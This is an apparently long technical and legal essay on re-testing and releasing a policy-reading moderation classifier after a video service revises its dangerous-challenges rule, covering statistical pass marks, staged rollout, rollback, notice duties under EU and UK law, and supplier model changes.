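The classifier flagged 352 of the 400 posts, two short of the 354 it needed to pass. Lowering the pass mark after seeing the result would leave the team without a fixed standard, even though a difference of two posts proves nothing, because every pass mark has near misses. The team can still check the labels. If 20 of the 400 posts don't really contain copyable details, a perfect classifier would flag only 380. Reviewers should reread the 48 missed posts mixed with about as many flagged ones, because if they reread only the misses, every correction would raise the score.

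The sample size also affects the classifier's chance of passing. A classifier that flags 88% of such reports in the long run would pass this test only about four times in ten. With 1,050 reports, it would pass about eight times in ten. If the service can't label that many, it will probably reject some classifiers that are good enough.

Both calculations assume that the 400 reports are independent, which news reports often aren't. Ten local stations may run the same agency story almost word for word, and the classifier will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong. If the 400 reports came from 40 such stories, and verdicts within a story had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 73 independent reports (400 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). The interval would widen to 79–94%. The simplest remedy is to take one report from each story.

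### Posts that must keep their verdict

On the 2,000 posts that must not change, the team compares one run under version 7 with one run of revision 30.

| | Right under version 8 | Wrong under version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right under version 7 | 1,818 | 42 |
| Wrong under version 7 | 18 | 122 |

Sixty verdicts (3%) flip under the new policy version, compared with 40 (2%) when the team reruns version 7 unchanged. The excess flip rate is therefore 1 percentage point.

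Accuracy drops from 93.0% to 91.8%. McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the drop, using only the posts whose verdict flipped. Two runs of the same classifier are interchangeable, so jitter should turn right verdicts wrong about as often as it turns wrong ones right. If the edit made no difference, the 60 flips would behave like 60 tosses of a coin. With *b* flips from right to wrong and *c* the other way, the test statistic is

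*(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|42 − 18| − 1)² / 60 = 23² / 60 = 8.8*

Subtracting 1 is the continuity correction, which accounts for flips coming in whole numbers. A value of 8.8 means that an edit that made no difference would produce a split at least this uneven with a probability of about 0.003, so revision 30 has almost certainly made the classifier worse on these posts.

McNemar's test can miss changes that show up in the excess flip rate. If the 60 flips had split evenly between newly right and newly wrong verdicts, accuracy would be unchanged and McNemar's test would detect no difference, but the excess flip rate would still be 1 point and 30 people would have a newly wrong verdict. However, the excess flip rate doesn't show whether the flips made accuracy better or worse, and it is imprecise here. If the two comparisons are treated as independent, 60 flips against 40 in 2,000 posts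 is compatible with an excess anywhere from almost zero to 2 points.

"No significant difference" is a poor pass mark because a small enough test will nearly always meet it. With a sixth of the posts and the same proportions, seven decisions would flip one way and three the other, and the p-value would be 0.34. The service should instead limit the loss itself, which here is a net 24 posts in 2,000, or 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. If the upper end of the interval has to stay below 1 point, a small test fails because its interval is too wide.

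### Ordinary traffic and boundary cases

If the 2,000 posts in the gold set were a random sample of all uploads, an excess flip rate of 1 percentage point would mean 10,000 changed verdicts a day. A gold set usually isn't a random sample, because teams fill it with difficult posts near the boundary of a rule. If these 2,000 posts represent only the 10,000 posts a day that concern dangerous challenges, the excess comes to 100 posts a day. The team therefore can't judge how serious the excess is without knowing how the posts were chosen.

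The service therefore needs separate samples and should never pool their results.

| | Random posts | Boundary cases |
|---|---|---|
| What they can estimate | How many of the day's verdicts will change | How well the classifier applies a particular rule |
| What they can reveal | Effects that nobody expected | Known kinds of mistake, such as a condition that spreads from A2 to A1 |
| What they miss | Rare posts: 10,000 contain about three news reports with copyable details | The effect on the whole service |
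| Labels needed | Only for posts that flip | For every post |

How large should the random sample be? The locality test on 10,000 posts found 15 flips beyond the jitter, which looked like 1,500 a day. Its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 26, or from 400 to 2,600 posts a day. Suppose the service accepts at most 300 unintended changes a day, as many as the edit is meant to make. With a jitter of *j* and a limit of *L*, a harmless edit has an 80% chance of staying provably under the limit if the sample has about

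*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2j / L²*

posts. With *j* = 0.0008 and *L* = 0.0003, that is about 140,000. Two runs of the old version and one of the new make 420,000 checks, which cost $3.36 at Zentropi's price for its small model or $840 with GPT-5.4.

Some mistakes are bad enough that the service will not accept even one in a test. Suppose it collects 3,000 flagrant violations, such as videos that coach children to hold their breath until they faint, and the new version flags them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but the service can be 95% confident that it is no higher than about 0.1%, because a classifier that missed one violation in a thousand would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, *n* items without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

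Allowing no misses also rejects some good classifiers. A classifier that misses 0.03% of flagrant violations is well within the 0.1% limit, but it has a 59% chance of missing at least one in a sample of 3,000 and failing the test. Allowing one miss in a sample of 4,750 gives the same limit and rejects such a classifier less often. The team has to choose between the two rules before it runs the test.

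### Tuning on the certification set

If a team reads the 48 missed news reports after a failure and rewords the prompt until it catches most of them, the score on the same test will rise, but it will no longer estimate how the classifier does on new posts.

A prompt can pass by chance. One that flags exactly 85% of such reports in the long run has about a 3% chance of reaching 354 out of 400. If the team tries twenty wordings that are all this good, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The true chance is lower because every wording is tested on the same 400 posts, so the results aren't independent. But the team would also be choosing wordings that suit those particular posts, which makes the bias worse.

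The service therefore splits its labelled posts by story into a development set and a certification set before anyone writes a prompt. Prompt writers can use the development set as often as they like. Someone outside their team holds the certification set and returns only totals and a pass or fail for each test. The prompt may not include examples from the certification set or from another station's version of a story in that set. After a failed attempt, the holder replaces the posts that must change with new ones, and the cost of labelling them gives the team a reason to wait until a prompt is ready before submitting it.

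On the development set, the team finds that revision 30 often misses reports that mention the amount in passing. The team adds the example of a news report that gives the amount and the time limit, and submits the result as revision 31.

| Test | Pass mark | Revision 30 | Revision 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 news reports with copyable details | Lower end of the interval at least 85% | 352 flagged, 84.4%: fail | 372 flagged, 90.1%: pass |
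| 2,000 posts that must not change | Net loss below 1 point at the upper end | 42 worse, 18 better, 2.0 points: fail | 23 worse, 19 better, 0.8 points: pass |
| Random posts | Excess flips at most 0.03% at the upper end | 0.26% (10,000 posts): fail | 0.026% (140,000 posts): pass |
| 3,000 flagrant violations | No misses | None: pass | None: pass |

Each extra test is another chance for a harmless edit to fail by bad luck. If the service also reported results for ten languages and rejected any prompt that did significantly worse in one of them, at the usual 5% threshold, a harmless edit would fail about 40% of the time. When the result in one language is poor, it is better to retest that language with more posts than to reject the prompt immediately.

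### From past traffic to live decisions

The certification set contains a few thousand chosen posts, and live traffic will include posts unlike any of them. The service therefore releases version 8 in stages and can stop the release at any stage.

Re-certification starts with a backtest, which runs the new version on past posts. OpenAI recommends this for finding overly broad definitions in a revised policy. At DoorDash, teams can run a whole chain of models or a single step on historical data, while people mark the results as correct or incorrect. Pereira gives an example of why testing the whole chain matters. DoorDash's cheap first model classified abusive messages as safe when they used abbreviations, so those messages never reached the language model. A backtest of the language model alone would not have found the fault.

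The video service keeps the text of every post for 30 days, so it can backtest version 8 on about 60,000 news reports about challenges. The backtest produces an average of about 300 new flags a day, but 480 on the day of a widely reported accident. It can't predict how people will respond to the new rule; some broadcasters, for example, will start to cut the details from their clips.

The next step is a silent run, also called shadow mode, in which the new version judges live posts alongside the old one but its verdicts have no effect. This exposes faults that appear only in live service, such as slow responses or a parser that can't read the new output. DoorDash first ran its phone call moderation in observe-only mode and let it interrupt calls only after the team had validated the thresholds (InfoQ, 2026). *After It Works*, Pereira's abstract for a talk announced for December 2026, lists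 shadow mode and backtesting among the ways DoorDash lets teams change a prompt or swap a model safely. A week-long silent run would cost the video service $56 or $14,000, depending on the model.

Software teams usually then release the new version to a small share of users. Releasing a policy this way may be unfair, because one broadcaster would lose a clip that another may keep. OpenAI's suggestion to compare alternative policy definitions in production has the same drawback. The video service can avoid it by applying version 8 to everyone from the announced date and limiting only the share of verdicts that take effect without human review. On 2 November, 5% of accounts get automatic decisions on newly flagged news reports. For the other 95%, and for all registered news outlets, a reviewer confirms each flag first. If 300 new flags arrive in a day, at most 15 take effect automatically,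 and the reviewers' decisions on the rest quickly show how often the classifier is wrong.

This arrangement also provides a comparison group. Pereira reports that incidents of verbal abuse fell by roughly half after DoorDash introduced SafeChat, but other changes over that period may have contributed to the drop. Two groups of accounts compared on the same day differ only in how the service treats them.

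The service sets its stop conditions before the release, so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident.

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Newly flagged news reports | 50 in an hour or 600 in a day | Automatic rollback |
| Unreadable answers | 1% over ten minutes | Automatic rollback |
| Confirmed excess flips outside news reports | 0.03% of a daily sample | Engineer on call decides within an hour |
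| New flags that reviewers reject | 20% of at least 100 | No increase in the automatic share |

If a fault made the classifier flag every news report about a challenge, about 83 an hour, the hourly limit would trigger after 36 minutes and the daily limit after more than seven hours. The backtest also helps in choosing the daily limit, because it shows that a limit of 400 would have stopped a correct release on the day of the accident.

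Rolling back a policy is harder than rolling back software. If the service restores DC-146 on 3 November, the classifier will again allow clips that the published rules forbid. The service must either publicly postpone version 8 or have people judge the news reports under version 8 until the classifier is ready. At a minute each, 2,000 reports a day take 33 hours, which is full-time work for about five reviewers. The team should arrange this and rehearse the switch before the release, so that a rollback isn't another rushed, untested change.

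### Emergency changes

A new dare can spread faster than reviewers can label 400 examples of it, so the service has an emergency release that expires after 72 hours. This release postpones most of the tests, but the service must still run all of them.

| When | What the team has to finish |
|---|---|
| Before release | 50 posts about the new dare, all flagged; 50 harmless posts that resemble them, none flagged; the 3,000 flagrant violations; 10,000 random posts in three runs |
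| Within 24 hours | All 2,000 posts that must not change |
| Within 48 hours | A full-sized set of labelled posts about the dare, and the 140,000 random posts |
| Within 72 hours | The usual approvals, or the release expires |

The random posts need 30,000 checks, which take about 43 minutes on spare capacity equal to what the live service uses. Labelling a hundred posts takes two people an hour or two. A short test can detect only large failures, since even fifty correct verdicts out of fifty are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. An emergency rule should therefore lead to a milder action, such as a lower ranking or a place in the review queue, unless the danger is severe.

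The expiry has to be automatic, because otherwise a temporary rule stays in force when nobody gets round to reviewing it. The manifest contains the expiry date, and when that date passes, the servers load the previous release unless someone has certified the new one. If the dare is still spreading after 72 hours and the tests aren't finished, people can judge the posts. The service should also count its emergencies, since a team that declares one every week is probably using the emergency route to avoid the tests.

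### A new model under the same policy

A change of model needs the full set of tests even when the policy stays the same. The existing labels are still valid, so nothing needs relabelling. But the tests have to cover more than they would after a policy edit, because the edit to A2 suggests where to look for side effects, while a new model can change any verdict under any rule.

The pass marks also apply differently. Suppose a new model flips 180 of 2,000 gold-set posts, 100 from wrong to right and 80 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 1 point, with an interval from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.3, so the model passes on accuracy. With a jitter of 2%, the excess flip rate is 7 points. Most of those flips correct errors or trade one error for another, but someone should read the 80 posts that are newly wrong. If 50 of them are doctors' warnings, the service would be making worse decisions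 for doctors while improving them for everyone else.

An operator that has a backup model needs to certify it too. DoorDash switches to an outside vendor's moderation model when its own servers fail, and its platform lets teams set a second prompt as a fallback if the first model is unavailable. If the backup isn't certified, an outage in November could put the video service back under version 7, or under a reading of version 8 that nobody has tested.

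### Planned changes in medical-device and AI law

Regulators of other products have already had to decide which software updates need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

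1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and says how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The 2024 edition recommends only a limited number of changes, each tied to a specific test, and all must stay within the device's intended use. A change that misses a performance target set in the plan can count as a deviation, and releasing it anyway generally makes the device illegal to sell. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

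Few makers use the option so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter that found that 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had authorised plans. Only 72% of those plans reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. The researchers call the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify its cause. Because so few devices have plans, there is little experience yet of how well they work.

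Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system already in use requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties. The rules for high-risk systems apply from late 2027 or 2028.

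CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes cases where the definition of substantial modification gives no clear answer. In one, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. It isn't obvious whether the modification is substantial if the retailer lowers the shortlist cutoff, retrains the system on newer data of the same kind, or receives a vendor update that replaces the underlying language model. CERRE also says that revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities may alter a system's risks. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle some of these cases.

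CERRE points out that because foreseen changes are exempt, providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could describe future changes so loosely that almost nothing later counts as unforeseen. The FDA prefers a few specific changes, each with its own test. This approach protects better against loose descriptions, and a content team can copy it directly. The video service could approve a template in advance for adding one sentence that names a new dare, along with the test that the sentence must pass. Its emergency releases would then rarely need new wording.

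CERRE also describes a hospital in which one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. If the maker of the first system updates it within an approved plan, the second may work less well because its inputs are different, even though nobody has changed it. The video service depends in the same way on its transcription software and its pre-filter. An update to either should trigger a test of the whole chain, even if the supplier's own tests show an improvement.

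Neither law was written for content policies, and judging posts on a video service is not one of the high-risk uses in the AI Act. The comparison is weakest on what counts as a right answer. When a company retrains software that looks for tumours, the patients in its test set have the same diagnoses as before. Version 8 changes the correct verdict on the broadcaster's clip, so the service has to rewrite part of the answer key before testing. The people who rewrite it work for the company that wants the change approved. An outside authority can also refuse a medical-device plan, whereas the head of policy, the engineering owner and legal counsel who sign for version 8 all work for the video service.

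## Telling users, customers and regulators about a change

The broadcaster can cut copyable details from its clips only if it learns about version 8 before uploading them. The video service therefore has to announce the change, explain each resulting removal and keep enough evidence to answer complaints. The same duties apply to a fixed rule. But an operator can change how a policy-reading classifier enforces the rules by editing text that users never see, and most laws on notice focus on the published terms.

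The table lists the main duties as they stand in December 2026. All of them apply already except the AI Act's logging rules.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Trigger | When | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 14 | All users | A significant change to the terms | No fixed period | The change |
| Same act, Article 17 | The user whose post the service restricts | Each removal, demotion or suspension | By the time the restriction starts | Facts, use of automation, the rule applied, ways to appeal |
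| Same act, Article 15 | The public | None | Every year | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| EU Regulation 2019/1150, Article 3 | Business users | Any change to the terms | At least 15 days before | The proposed change, in a form they can keep |
| UK Online Safety Act | Users, through the terms | Use of software to find harmful posts | While the software is in use | The kind of technology, when it runs and how it works |
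| California's SB 53 | The public | A material change to a frontier safety framework | Within 30 days after | The new framework and a justification |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Authorities, on request | Operation of a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Logs, kept for at least six months |

The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act apply to a classifier that moderates users' posts. Regulation 2019/1150 also applies when the posts belong to businesses that sell to consumers through the service. SB 53 and the AI Act's logging rules do not apply to such a classifier.

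### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers services that store or pass on what users provide. Article 14 requires their terms to explain any restrictions on users' content and the tools that enforce them, including algorithms. Services must also inform users of "any significant change to the terms and conditions". The act does not define "significant", but recital 45 gives a change in the rules on permitted content as an example, so version 8 qualifies.

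The DSA does not settle whether a changed term binds users if the service did not tell them about the change. *DSA decoded 7 the small print terms and conditions*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, suggests that consumer law may fill this gap, since unfair terms do not bind consumers. Regulators can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for each restriction. If the restriction rests on the service's own rules, the statement must refer to the "contractual ground" and explain why the post is incompatible with it. It must also state whether software detected the post or took part in the decision. The article doesn't require an account of how the model computed its verdict, which a classifier's written reasoning may not reflect. The service can meet the duty to explain by quoting the words in the post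 that break the rule, which anyone can check.

Article 15 of the DSA requires an annual report to include indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. Small companies are exempt, and very large platforms must report twice a year. A single yearly figure can mislead if the policy changes during the year. In 2026, version 7 applies for 305 days and version 8 for 60. If 4% of flags were wrong under version 7 and 10% under version 8, with the same number of flags each day, the year's average would be 5%, half the error rate of the version in use when the report appears. The service should give a figure for each version.

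Reversals on appeal are also a poor measure of error. If 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong but only a fifth of the affected users appeal, the service will reverse about 20, or 2% of the removals, even though the true error rate is 10%.

Under Article 20, users of all but small platforms have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise each decision, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

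### Business users and the unfinished repeal

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) gives business users a fixed notice period. It covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, so it probably protects a broadcaster that sells channel memberships on the video service, but may not protect one that only posts free clips.

The 15 days are a minimum, and the period must be longer if businesses need time for technical or commercial changes. A change made without the required notice is void. legalblog.ie's *Online Intermediation [EU]* lists two exceptions, for legal obligations and for unforeseen, imminent cybersecurity risks. Neither covers a new dare that spreads overnight, so an emergency release should name the dare under an existing public rule, such as the ban on encouraging dangerous stunts. A new rule would normally have to wait 15 days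 for these users.

The regulation may be repealed or amended. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would end the 15-day notice but keep, until the end of 2032, the duty to give businesses reasons for a restriction. In May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, circulated a compromise that would instead amend the regulation, deleting Article 8, which restricts retroactive changes, but keeping the articles on notice and reasons. The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), keeps that compromise and retains a review every three years.

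The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, that position would repeal parts of the regulation, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026. Even a quick agreement would need formal adoption and publication, so operators should plan for the existing 15-day rule to apply in December 2026.

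### Britain, California and the AI Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 directly concerns this policy because the Act's list of content harmful to children includes material that encourages or gives instructions for a challenge or stunt highly likely to cause serious injury. A service that uses software to find such material must describe the software in its terms. Users can complain if the software restricts their posts in a way the terms did not lead them to expect.

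The provider must assess the risks of a "significant change" to any aspect of a service's design or operation before making it. It must also keep written records of its risk assessments and of the measures it takes to comply. Unlike the DSA's trigger, this one covers how the service operates, not only the wording of its terms. A prompt edit that changes thousands of verdicts could meet it even if the public policy stays the same.

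The act places further duties on the largest services, which the regulator Ofcom lists as Category 1. They may remove users' posts only in accordance with their terms, and the terms must be detailed enough for users to be reasonably certain when a removal is justified. These duties bind a service only if it is on Ofcom's register and the duties have taken effect.

Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most capable AI models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, if its annual revenue is above $500 million. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. An edit to the video service's policy on dares doesn't trigger this duty. A change to a developer's own classifier for biological threats is more relevant, but the duty still applies only if the framework itself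 is materially modified. If the framework promises only "classifiers that block dangerous requests", the developer can rewrite the classifier's prompt without modifying the framework.

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An operator that used a policy-reading classifier to screen job applicants would have to keep its logs for at least six months.

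### When only the prompt changes

Suppose an engineer deletes the words "passed from viewer to viewer" from the prompt's definition of a dangerous challenge, because the public policy has no such limit. The service receives 4,000 videos of one-off stunts a day, and the classifier now flags 700 more of them, even though the public policy hasn't changed.

An operator can make a reasonable case that the DSA requires no notice. Article 14 concerns changes to the terms, which the act defines as clauses that govern the contract between the service and its users. Users never see the prompt or agree to it. It resembles the handbook for human reviewers, and users don't expect an email whenever a service retrains its reviewers. The stunts were already forbidden, so the edit only improves enforcement of an existing rule. If every such edit required a message, users would soon ignore them all, including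 the one about version 8.

The opposing case relies on the same definition, which covers clauses "irrespective of their name or form". For a user whose videos are removed, the prompt determines what the service permits. Recital 45 also mentions changes that could directly affect users' ability to use the service. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* emphasises that Article 14 governs enforcement as well as wording. A service must apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and with due regard to users' fundamental rights. A sudden, unexplained reversal would be hard to call diligent if the service had left the same kind of stunt up for years.

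I think the operator has the better argument on the act's wording in the stunt example, because the edit brings enforcement closer to the published rule. The argument fails if the prompt goes beyond that rule. If the engineer added a ban on all videos of people eating spices, the service would have no contractual ground to cite under Article 17 for removing one. It would first have to change its public policy, which would require notice.

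Regulation 2019/1150 gives business users a stronger argument because its definition of terms and conditions includes "specifications" that the service sets on its own, whatever their name or form. A broadcaster could argue that a text that sets out the exact criteria for judging its clips is a specification. The service could reply that a specification must govern the contract, not merely guide one party's software. The wording allows both readings.

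### A trigger based on the measured effect

The legal test doesn't cover policy edits that keep the meaning but change the verdicts, or a new model under an unchanged policy. The service can cover both by promising notice when a test shows a large enough effect on verdicts, whether the policy or the model changed. No law sets this threshold, so the one below is a proposal.

The service chooses groups of posts in advance, such as news reports, medical warnings and stunt videos. For each group, it measures the excess flip rate, counting only changes from "allowed" to "violation". If *a* of *n* posts change that way under the new release and *b* when the old release runs again, the 95% interval is about

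*(a − b) / n ± 1.96 × √(a + b) / n*

The service gives notice if the upper end of the interval reaches 1% in any group. With 2,000 posts in each test, the results might be as follows.

| Change | *b* | *a* | Excess and interval | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8, on news reports | 7 | 307 | 15.0% (13.3 to 16.7) | Yes |
| "Passed from viewer to viewer" deleted, on stunt videos | 10 | 360 | 17.5% (15.6 to 19.4) | Yes |
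| Comma corrected in A1, on warnings | 6 | 8 | 0.1% (−0.3 to 0.5) | No |
| New model snapshot, on warnings | 6 | 66 | 3.0% (2.2 to 3.8) | Yes |

As in re-certification, a team can't avoid a limit on the upper end of the confidence interval by running a small test. With only 200 posts, one flip in each comparison would put the upper end at 1.4%.

A team should compare each new release with the one in force at the last notice. Otherwise it could make ten edits that each change 0.3% of the verdicts, 3% in total, without reaching the limit.

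The choice of groups is the weakest part of the proposal. A change that removed every video posted by a small community of free divers would be too small to notice in a sample of all sports videos. The service should add a group whenever complaints show it has missed one. It should also lower the limit when the penalty is severe, because losing an account is worse than losing a place in the recommendations.

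The service can give notice by listing every measured change on a public page and messaging only the accounts that have recently posted in the affected group. The page also needs an entry for posts that become allowed, since viewers may care about them, but the people who wrote those posts don't need a warning.

### Whether notices help people evade the rules

People can also use a detailed notice to stay just inside the rule. For version 8, that is mostly the intended result. A broadcaster that reads the notice and leaves out the amount of cinnamon has complied, and viewers have less to copy.

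The objection is stronger when a notice reveals how the classifier detects violations. If the service published its whole prompt, anyone could exploit A1's unconditional exemption by opening a set of instructions with "Doctors warn". Publishing the score at which the pre-filter passes a post would be equally unwise. Users don't need to know the whole prompt or the score to comply.

Secrecy gives limited protection against someone willing to experiment. Suppose a user prepares ten versions of a clip, from the most detailed to the least. If the verdicts are consistent, four uploads are enough to find the point at which the service starts allowing the clip, because the user can try a middle version first and halve the remaining range each time. Account penalties make this harder, but people with many accounts can share what they learn. A vague notice hurts ordinary users, who won't run such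 experiments, more than it hurts determined evaders.

Existing law allows some secrecy. The DSA requires no statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The video service can likewise publish the rule and its examples, state that it is withholding the detection methods, and keep the complete text for an auditor. It should also fix the gap in A1, because keeping the gap secret does not close it.

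### The notice for version 8

The service sends the notice on 1 October 2026, 32 days before version 8 takes effect. This meets the 15-day minimum and gives newsrooms time to change their editing guidelines.

> From 09:00 UTC on 2 November 2026, news reports about dangerous challenges must leave out details that a viewer could copy, such as amounts, materials and time limits. You can still report that a challenge exists and that people have been hurt. This is version 8 of the rule, and posts uploaded before then stay under version 7. Software that reads our policies makes most first decisions, and a person reviews every appeal. You can compare the old and new texts on our policy page.

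Announcing the exact hour when version 8 takes effect prevents disputes over posts uploaded that day. During the ten minutes the servers take to switch releases, some posts uploaded after 09:00 may still get a version 7 verdict. If the classifier wrongly allows one, the service can judge it again under version 8, because the upload time decides which rule applies.

### Old posts and pending appeals

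The DSA does not specify whether a new rule applies to posts that are already online. Version 8 would serve its purpose better if it covered them, because viewers can copy a dare from an old clip as easily as from a new one. This would also be feasible. Checking a year's 730,000 news reports about challenges with Zentropi's small model would cost about $6. Reviewing the roughly 110,000 that contain copyable details would take one reviewer about a year, at a minute each.

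The argument for leaving older clips alone is fairness, because the people who uploaded them followed the rule in force at the time. For business users, there is also a legal argument. Eubelius' *More protection for undertakings that offer goods and services through online platforms* explains that changes to the terms can't, in principle, have retroactive effect. The service could reply that it applies version 8 only to showing the clip after 2 November, not to the upload. That reply doesn't justify a penalty on the account, which would punish the broadcaster for something that was permitted at the time.

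The video service leaves old posts under version 7. If an old clip later causes injuries and the service decides to remove it, the service should first give the broadcaster a chance to cut the details, and should not penalize the broadcaster's account. The service can't quietly drop old clips from its recommendations instead, because demotion is also a restriction that requires a statement of reasons. Correcting a spelling mistake in a title leaves a clip under version 7, but replacing the video brings it under version 8.

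Appeals start from the policy version that applied when the service made its decision. But Article 20 of the DSA requires a platform to reverse a decision if the complaint shows that the post "is not incompatible" with its terms, and the present tense could refer to today's terms. The service can respect both readings by applying the more lenient version.

| Under the version applied at removal | Under the current version | Result of the appeal |
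|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | Restore the post and record an error |
| Allowed | Violation | Restore the post and record an error |
| Violation | Allowed | Restore the post, but record no error |
| Violation | Violation | Keep the post down |

If the classifier wrongly removed a news report on 20 October and the appeal reaches a reviewer on 5 November, the case belongs in the second row if the report gives copyable details. The reviewer restores the report, even though it would be a violation if the broadcaster uploaded it on 5 November. The third row would matter if version 9 dropped the condition on news reports again.

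### A statement of reasons that names the version

On 4 November, the broadcaster uploads a new report that again gives the amount and the time limit. The classifier flags it, and a reviewer confirms the flag. The statement of reasons could contain the following.

| Required information | Text of the statement |
|---|---|
| Restriction | We removed your video of 4 November 2026 in all countries, with no end date. |
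| Facts | The report says how much cinnamon the players swallow and how long they have. We found it in a routine check, not through a complaint. |
| Automation | Software flagged the video. A member of staff reviewed it and made the decision. |
| Rule | Dangerous challenges policy, version 8, in force since 09:00 UTC on 2 November 2026, clauses 4.2 and 4.4. |
| Explanation | Clause 4.2 forbids showing how to do a challenge. The exception for news in clause 4.4 does not apply, because a viewer could copy these two details. |
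| Appeal | You can complain to us free of charge within six months, and a person will review the complaint. You can also use an out-of-court dispute body or go to court. |

The template takes the version and its start time from the decision record. If it pulled the current version from the policy page instead, a delayed statement about an October removal would cite a rule that did not exist then. The reviewer should write the explanation or check it.

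News outlets may have a right to reply before a platform removes their content. Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, a very large platform must generally send a recognised media provider its reasons and give it 24 hours to reply before restricting content under the platform's own terms. The article exempts measures to protect minors under the DSA. A policy on dangerous dares may fall under that exemption, but a service that relies on it should record why it thinks the exemption applies, since waiting a day would avoid the dispute.

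### How long to keep the evidence

A user who receives a statement of reasons on 1 November 2026 can complain until the start of May 2027. In practice, the service needs version 7, the matching edition of the reviewers' handbook, and people who can still apply that version at least until the last of these complaints is closed, and court cases may come later.

The service plans to delete undisputed posts from its log after 30 days, but it should keep the text of every reported post for the full complaint period, because people who report a post as illegal can also complain if the service leaves it up. Very large platforms must keep the supporting documents for their yearly risk assessments for at least three years, including any evidence about the classifier that an assessment relies on.

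The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. A possible future audit is a weak justification for storing a million posts a day, but a much better one for keeping the policy texts, manifests and test totals, which contain little or no personal data and can stay in the archive indefinitely.

### When a supplier changes the model

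An operator that buys moderation from a supplier receives such notices. OpenAI's guide to its moderation endpoint, which returns a score for each category of harm, warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that customers may need to recalibrate policies based on the scores. For an earlier text model, OpenAI let customers choose between a "latest" name, which moved to new models automatically, and a "stable" name, for which it promised notice before an update.

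The warning matters because a score of 0.80 may not mean the same thing from one model to the next. Suppose the video service flags comments with such a score, and reviewers label enough of them to compare the two models.

| Model and cutoff | Flags a day | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.80 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| New model, 0.80 | 1,500 | 1,125 | 75% |
| New model, 0.88 | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |
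| New model, 0.90 | 850 | 765 | 90% |

If the service keeps its current cutoff with the new model, wrong flags rise from 100 a day to 375. Raising the cutoff to 0.88 returns the reviewers' workload to its earlier level, but the flags are still less accurate than before. Raising it to 0.90 restores the accuracy, but the classifier then finds 135 fewer violations than the old model did. No cutoff in the table matches the old model on both accuracy and violations found, so the service may prefer to keep the old model for as long as the supplier allows.

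To plan for a model change, customers need the date, the names of both snapshots, any changes to the category definitions, and a period when both models are available for comparison. A general warning that scores may change isn't enough. Customers whose classifier returns only a label have no cutoff to adjust, so they also need time to rewrite the prompt if the new model responds to it differently. An operator that gives its own business users 15 days' notice and needs two weeks for testing should ask its supplier for at least 30 days' notice.

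## Auditing the classifier from outside

When a supplier changes a model without notice, customers can find out only by sending the same text again and comparing the results. Likewise, researchers and journalists checking the video service can upload posts and see what happens, but they can't inspect the system. An auditor with a contract or a legal mandate may also read the logs and sometimes run the model. The table uses invented results to show what each kind of access can establish.

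| Access | A claim the auditor can confirm | A claim the auditor can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading posts | The service removed 18 of 20 test reports that gave the amount and the time limit | It removed them because of version 8 |
| Reading the logs and policy versions | The records show that release DC-147 judged all 20 under version 8 | The classifier would have allowed them under version 7 |
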